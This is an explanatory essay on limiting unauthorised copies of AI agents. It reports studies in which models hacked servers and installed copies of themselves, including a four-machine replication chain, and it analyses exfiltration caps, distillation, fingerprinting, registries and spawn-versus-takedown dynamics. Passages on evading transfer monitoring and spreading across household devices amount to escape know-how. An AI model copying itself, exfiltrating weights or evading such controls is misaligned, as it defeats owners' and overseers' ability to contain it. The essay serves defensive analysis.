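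*S-money* is an alternative that doesn't need quantum memory. According to Kukharchyk and colleagues, its security relies on limits on how fast messages can travel between trusted agents in different places, and researchers have recently built a version. An owner who can place trusted agents everywhere could run an ordinary registry instead.

A one-shot payment key would have to survive from one payment to the next. An agent that pays 300 invoices a day signs about every five minutes, but it may be idle for a whole weekend, which is longer than even the 18-hour record. B could regularly generate a fresh key and sign its authority over to that key, much as it would renew a lease. If B missed a renewal, the agent would lose its authority.

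Protecting the weights directly would take at least one qubit for each of their 1.12 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 225 KB in 180 microseconds, so the compact memory would lose the start of the model long before the rest arrived.

The owner can avoid this by encrypting the weights conventionally, leaving the 140 GB on C's disk and putting only the 32-byte data key into qubits. By the formula above, about 2,100 qubits would be enough. Proof that C has deleted the key is then proof that the file has been cryptographically erased. This would let the owner keep a spare copy near B and later make it provably useless. Without quantum states, the owner would have to trust C's hardware or operator to do this.

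But it works only while C is a spare. Once C has read the data key to run the agent, deleting the qubits doesn't prove that C no longer has the key.

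## Copies that escape the registry

A machine that has read the data key can keep the weights, and the owner's registry can no longer control their use. A's operator could start the model on a third machine, C, without contacting the key service. So could a thief or anyone who downloads a published model. An AI agent might also copy a model to a computer it has broken into, and several groups have tested whether current models can do this.

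In 2025, leading AI models could do only parts of the work of copying themselves to other computers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divided this work into component tasks and tested seven leading models on them. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and to keep their access.

### Palisade Research's experiments

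In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested hacking and replication together for Palisade Research. Earlier experiments had given the model access to a second computer, but here an agent had to break into it and then install a complete model, the software that runs the model and the program that turns it into an agent. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

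The researchers made the break-in easy. Each target ran an undefended web application that had one planted weakness and contained login details for the server. The prompt named the target and told the agent to make the copy, so the study tested whether models can make a copy, not whether they would do so unasked.

| Model | Model it copied | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all attempts |
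|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
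| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of an open model, about 119 GB, to copy instead. Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate shows that it can install another company's model on a badly protected server. To copy itself, it would first have to get its own weights out of the servers where it runs, which the study didn't test.

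Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4. Both succeeded in a third of their attempts, but GPT-5.4 had to install a 119 GB model, while Qwen3.6-27B only had to install its own, smaller model. With 36 and 48 attempts, the true success rates could also be far apart.

Most models had more trouble getting a copy running than breaking in. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target every time but rarely got a copy running. Real servers seldom expose login details in this way, so breaking in would probably be the harder part there.

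In a further test, the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The model broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and started it. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened, although the researchers had set up each machine in advance with the address of the next target.

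Such chains are less reliable than single copies. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers began each stage from a copy that had already succeeded, and measured success rates of 19, 9 and 6 percent over three stages. If the stages are independent, an unaided chain of three would succeed in

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one attempt in a thousand. An agent that can try again after a failure would do better.

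Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Futurism, compared the test environments to soft jelly and expects much less success in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues partly agree. They think finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. An expert cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers the trend the new finding. The trend is hard to dismiss because Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4.

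### Small models on household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's William Zhou and Daniel Freeman warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves across TV boxes, smart ovens and similar devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) gives their three main results:

- A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.
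- The researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second. (A token is a word or part of one.)
- In a closed network of eight simulated Android devices, a model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle.

At 0.39 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that a self-copying program could need days for parts of the process on hardware this slow, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

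Together, the three results do not show a small model copying itself. The simulated devices let anyone connect without a login, so Zhou and Freeman call their success rate an upper bound. The model that directed the copying was too large for the devices and ran on a separate server. Switching off that server would presumably have ended the spread, whereas the warning concerns a replicator with no central point to switch off. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The researchers roughly estimate that a model that small will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

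Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. The critics are right about what the experiments demonstrated, but that doesn't show whether the forecast is right. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models for AI developers, disagreed with the forecast by a matter of months. He told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he wouldn't have expected the danger until the following summer.

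Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who studies networks of hijacked devices, told Engadget that a model split over many devices is different from a worm that puts a full copy of itself on each. He expects most devices in a real attack to hold only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Counting infected devices would then overstate the number of copies, since 15 TV boxes that jointly run one model are a single instance.

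### Weights that need no key

A key service can't prevent copies of a published model by withholding the data key, because the public weights aren't encrypted. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a public collection of models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, and it happened most often with Opus 4.6.

Secret weights are in the same position once somebody has held them unencrypted, because a new data key doesn't affect that copy.

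Single authority is less affected, because the copy on C can't sign with B's payment key and any short-lived credentials it took soon expire. But the copy can still do business under another name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that controlling a cryptocurrency wallet requires its key, not a verified identity. The bank's checks protect only the owner's account, not the people who deal with the copy.

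### Copies that differ from the original

An inspector who finds a model on C could hash its files and compare the result with the owner's, but this detects only exact copies. The 35 GB version of the weights answers most questions much as the 140 GB original does, yet its hash is different. *Fine-tuning*, a short period of further training, also changes the hash. It can remove a model's refusals of harmful requests too, which Canal told Engadget nobody has a robust way to prevent.

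A copy can even consist of entirely new weights. In *distillation*, someone sends the original many prompts, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training adjusts the second model's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ( yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ ),

where p_θ is the probability that the second model gives to each next token. The lower L is, the more likely the second model is to produce the original's answers. No weight of the original ever leaves its machine. The imitation may be poor at tasks that the prompts didn't cover, but it needs no key and no break-in. The same possibility of learning a program from its outputs limits quantum copy protection.

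A copied agent may also run without the original's weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents defined by a few small text files, such as those built with the open-source agent framework OpenClaw. Such an agent can replicate by copying those files to a new machine and using whatever model it finds there or can reach online. This fits Zhao and Zhao's view that an agent's model is replaceable. These copies depend more on outside services than copies with their own weights do, so a model provider could stop some of them by closing their accounts.

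Air and colleagues expect a runaway system to consider both distillation and a substitute model, because either could let it run on cheaper hardware.

### Limiting the data that leaves

Because the weights are large, the owner can slow their escape by capping how fast A may send data out. The time a copy takes to leave is its size divided by the permitted rate. The table assumes that a million answers have 500 tokens each, at about four bytes a token, and that the agent's text files take up 100 KB.

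| What leaves A | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 MB a second | At 40 KB a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 140 GB | Just under 2 minutes | 39 hours | 41 days |
| Compressed weights | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 10 hours | 10 days |
| A million answers for distillation | 2 GB | 2 seconds | 33 minutes | 14 hours |
| Text files that define the agent | 100 KB | Under a millisecond | 0.1 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
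| Payment key | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

A cap on outgoing data only delays a copy, so it helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it finishes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At 1 MB a second, the compressed weights could be copied out within a day. At 40 KB a second, the transfer would take ten days. That cap still allows about 10,000 tokens of text a second, far more than an agent that pays invoices needs, though a service with many users might exceed it.

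The cap can stay in place when the agent moves from A to B, because the owner can send B the encrypted weights in advance from separate storage, leaving A to send only the agent's memory and state. The cap has to apply to the machines' combined output, because ten servers sending 1 MB a second each can send out the compressed weights in one hour. Whoever enforces it must be independent of A's operator, who could otherwise lift the cap or carry a disk out of the building. The cap does not prevent distillation through a service's normal answers, because the service has to send those answers to work.

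Even without a cap, a large transfer may attract attention. O'Reilly told The Guardian, as repeated by Futurism, that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine would be extremely conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine where people work with AI, and that their agents used several transfer methods, so there was no fixed pattern to look for. O'Reilly's point is convincing for an ordinary office network but weaker for the powerful GPU servers that a large model needs, which tend to be in places where such transfers happen every day.

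A replicator could also split a model across household devices. At four bits per weight, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 GB, or less than 1 GB on each of 15 devices, which few home users would notice. The split would make the replicator slower but less conspicuous.

### Recognising a model by its answers

If someone has altered the weights and offers the model as a service, the owner may still recognise it by its behaviour. A behavioural *fingerprint* is a set of prompts and the original model's typical answers to them. The owner sends the same prompts to the suspect model and counts how many answers match.

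Suppose there are 50 prompts, and the owner declares a match if at least 28 answers agree. For illustration, assume that an exact copy gives the original's answer 80 percent of the time, an unrelated model 30 percent and a heavily fine-tuned copy 50 percent. If the prompts are independent, the number of matching answers follows a binomial distribution, and the test gives these results:

| Suspect model | Expected matching answers | Chance that the test declares a match |
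|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 40 | More than 99.99% |
| Heavily fine-tuned copy | 25 | 24% |
| Unrelated model | 15 | 0.01% |

Under these assumptions, the test almost never misses an exact copy, but it misses three out of four fine-tuned copies. Lowering the threshold would catch more fine-tuned copies but also falsely match more unrelated models. Even at the original threshold, a search through a million unrelated models would produce more than a hundred false matches, so a match should lead to closer investigation before any accusation.

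A developer can make the fingerprint more distinctive by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. An unrelated model would hardly ever give that answer by chance. But fine-tuning may remove this behavior, and someone who discovers the prompt can block it.

Even an accurate fingerprint identifies only the model, not the instance, because the authorised agent on B and a stolen copy on C give the same answers. If the weights are public, thousands of people may be running them lawfully, and a match does not show who started this instance. The owner also has to be able to query the suspected copy, which won't be possible if a thief uses it privately.

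### Registering replicas

Another approach is to leave escaped copies alone but make it hard for them to do business. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a legal registry in which every AI system has an entry linked to at least one identified person or company. Each entry comes with digital legal rules, which software evaluates every time the agent acts. The definition of an AI agent expressly includes one that another agent creates, even as a copy of itself, so being identical to its parent does not entitle a copy to use the parent's entry.

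Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. Suppose the agent on B has a registry entry that lists its owner and current public key. A supplier looks up the entry, checks the agent's signature and accepts the order. The copy on C can't produce that signature, and if it has no entry of its own, the supplier refuses to deal with it. The supplier doesn't have to find C or know how many copies exist.

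This extends single authority from the agent's own accounts to everyone who uses the registry. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A registry entry identifies the responsible party, so if C's agent gets one, a court knows whom to pursue.

The registry is much less useful for counting. *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of agents on blockchains by Xia and colleagues, raises the difficulty of counting distinct agents. One operator could register the same model a hundred times under different names and keys, with slightly altered weights. Another could run a hundred instances behind one entry and one signing service. The registry would show a hundred agents in the first case and one in the second, although the same number of instances may be running. Comparing hashes would miss the altered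 copies, and comparing fingerprints would group together unrelated businesses that use the same public model.

A registry can avoid the problem by counting responsible people instead of instances. For example, it could require a deposit for each entry and hold the registered person liable for everything done under it. Arbel and colleagues' A-corp works in a similar way. An owner who wants only one instance would still need a lease or a key service to limit how many run under that entry.

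Refusing unregistered copies also works only where services check for registration. A copy can trade with people who don't check, or pay a person to register it. Qu and colleagues list services that already accept cryptocurrency for access to language models, and expect more cloud companies to accept it. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of AULA's limits, and leave practical testing to future work.

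### When copies appear faster than they disappear

If copies keep spreading despite these measures, their number depends on how fast defenders remove them. Qu and colleagues examine agents that could earn money, rent computers and start copies of themselves without human help. Such an agent no longer depends on one machine, because its line of copies continues when one of them stops. Persistence becomes practical, they write, when

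λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new instances appear and λ_takedown the rate at which others remove them.

The effect is easiest to see if both are rates per instance. Let N₀ be the number of instances at the start and t the time in days. The expected number is then

N(t) = N₀ e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) t).

Suppose ten instances are running and each starts 0.2 new ones a day, or one every five days. If defenders remove instances at a rate of 0.1 a day, so that each lasts ten days on average, there will be about 27 after ten days and 200 after thirty. At a removal rate of 0.3 a day, fewer than four will be left after ten days and probably none after thirty.

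Anthropic's post refers to a "doubling time of days", according to the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. If the number of instances doubled every three days, the spawn rate would exceed the takedown rate by about 0.23 per instance per day. To stop the growth, defenders would have to remove roughly another fifth of the instances every day.

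The inequality leaves out chance, which matters most at the beginning. In the growing case above, a single first instance has an even chance of dying out with all its descendants, because

λ_takedown / λ_spawn = 0.1 / 0.2 = 1/2.

With ten instances, all ten lines have to die out, and the chance falls to (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

It also treats the rates as constant. A response team may be able to remove only 20 instances a day, however many there are. If each instance starts a new one every five days on average, 50 instances add ten a day, and the team can reduce their number. Above 100, new instances start faster than the team can remove them, which is a strong argument for acting early.

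The spawn rate will fall as vulnerable machines run out. If an agent finds its targets by random search, securing half of them halves its spawn rate, and in the example that alone would stop the growth. Many of the proposed defences are therefore old ones. Engadget mentions Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords, which lowers the spawn rate, and internet providers that restrict infected customers to a short list of safe websites, which raises the takedown rate. A single cloud company can also close a thousand rented machines in an afternoon if it can identify which ones the agent is using.

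An agent that rents its computers has to pay for them too. Qu and colleagues state this as a separate condition,

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry,

where E[R] is the expected revenue and the costs are for running the model, using tools, renting machines, making transactions and repeating failed work. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, or $29 a day. According to Air and colleagues, a GPU able to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day, so this agent would barely have covered the cheapest machine, before any other costs. Hijacked machines cost nothing to rent, and the condition is then much easier to meet.

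Defenders can also exploit shared funds. Qu and colleagues note that if all the copies draw on one wallet, whoever controls it can withdraw the money and hinder every copy. Copies with independent wallets avoid this weakness, but each has to earn enough to cover its own costs.

Finally, the two rates describe running instances, not stored files. Even if defenders switched off every instance, someone with the 35 GB on a disk could start a new one.
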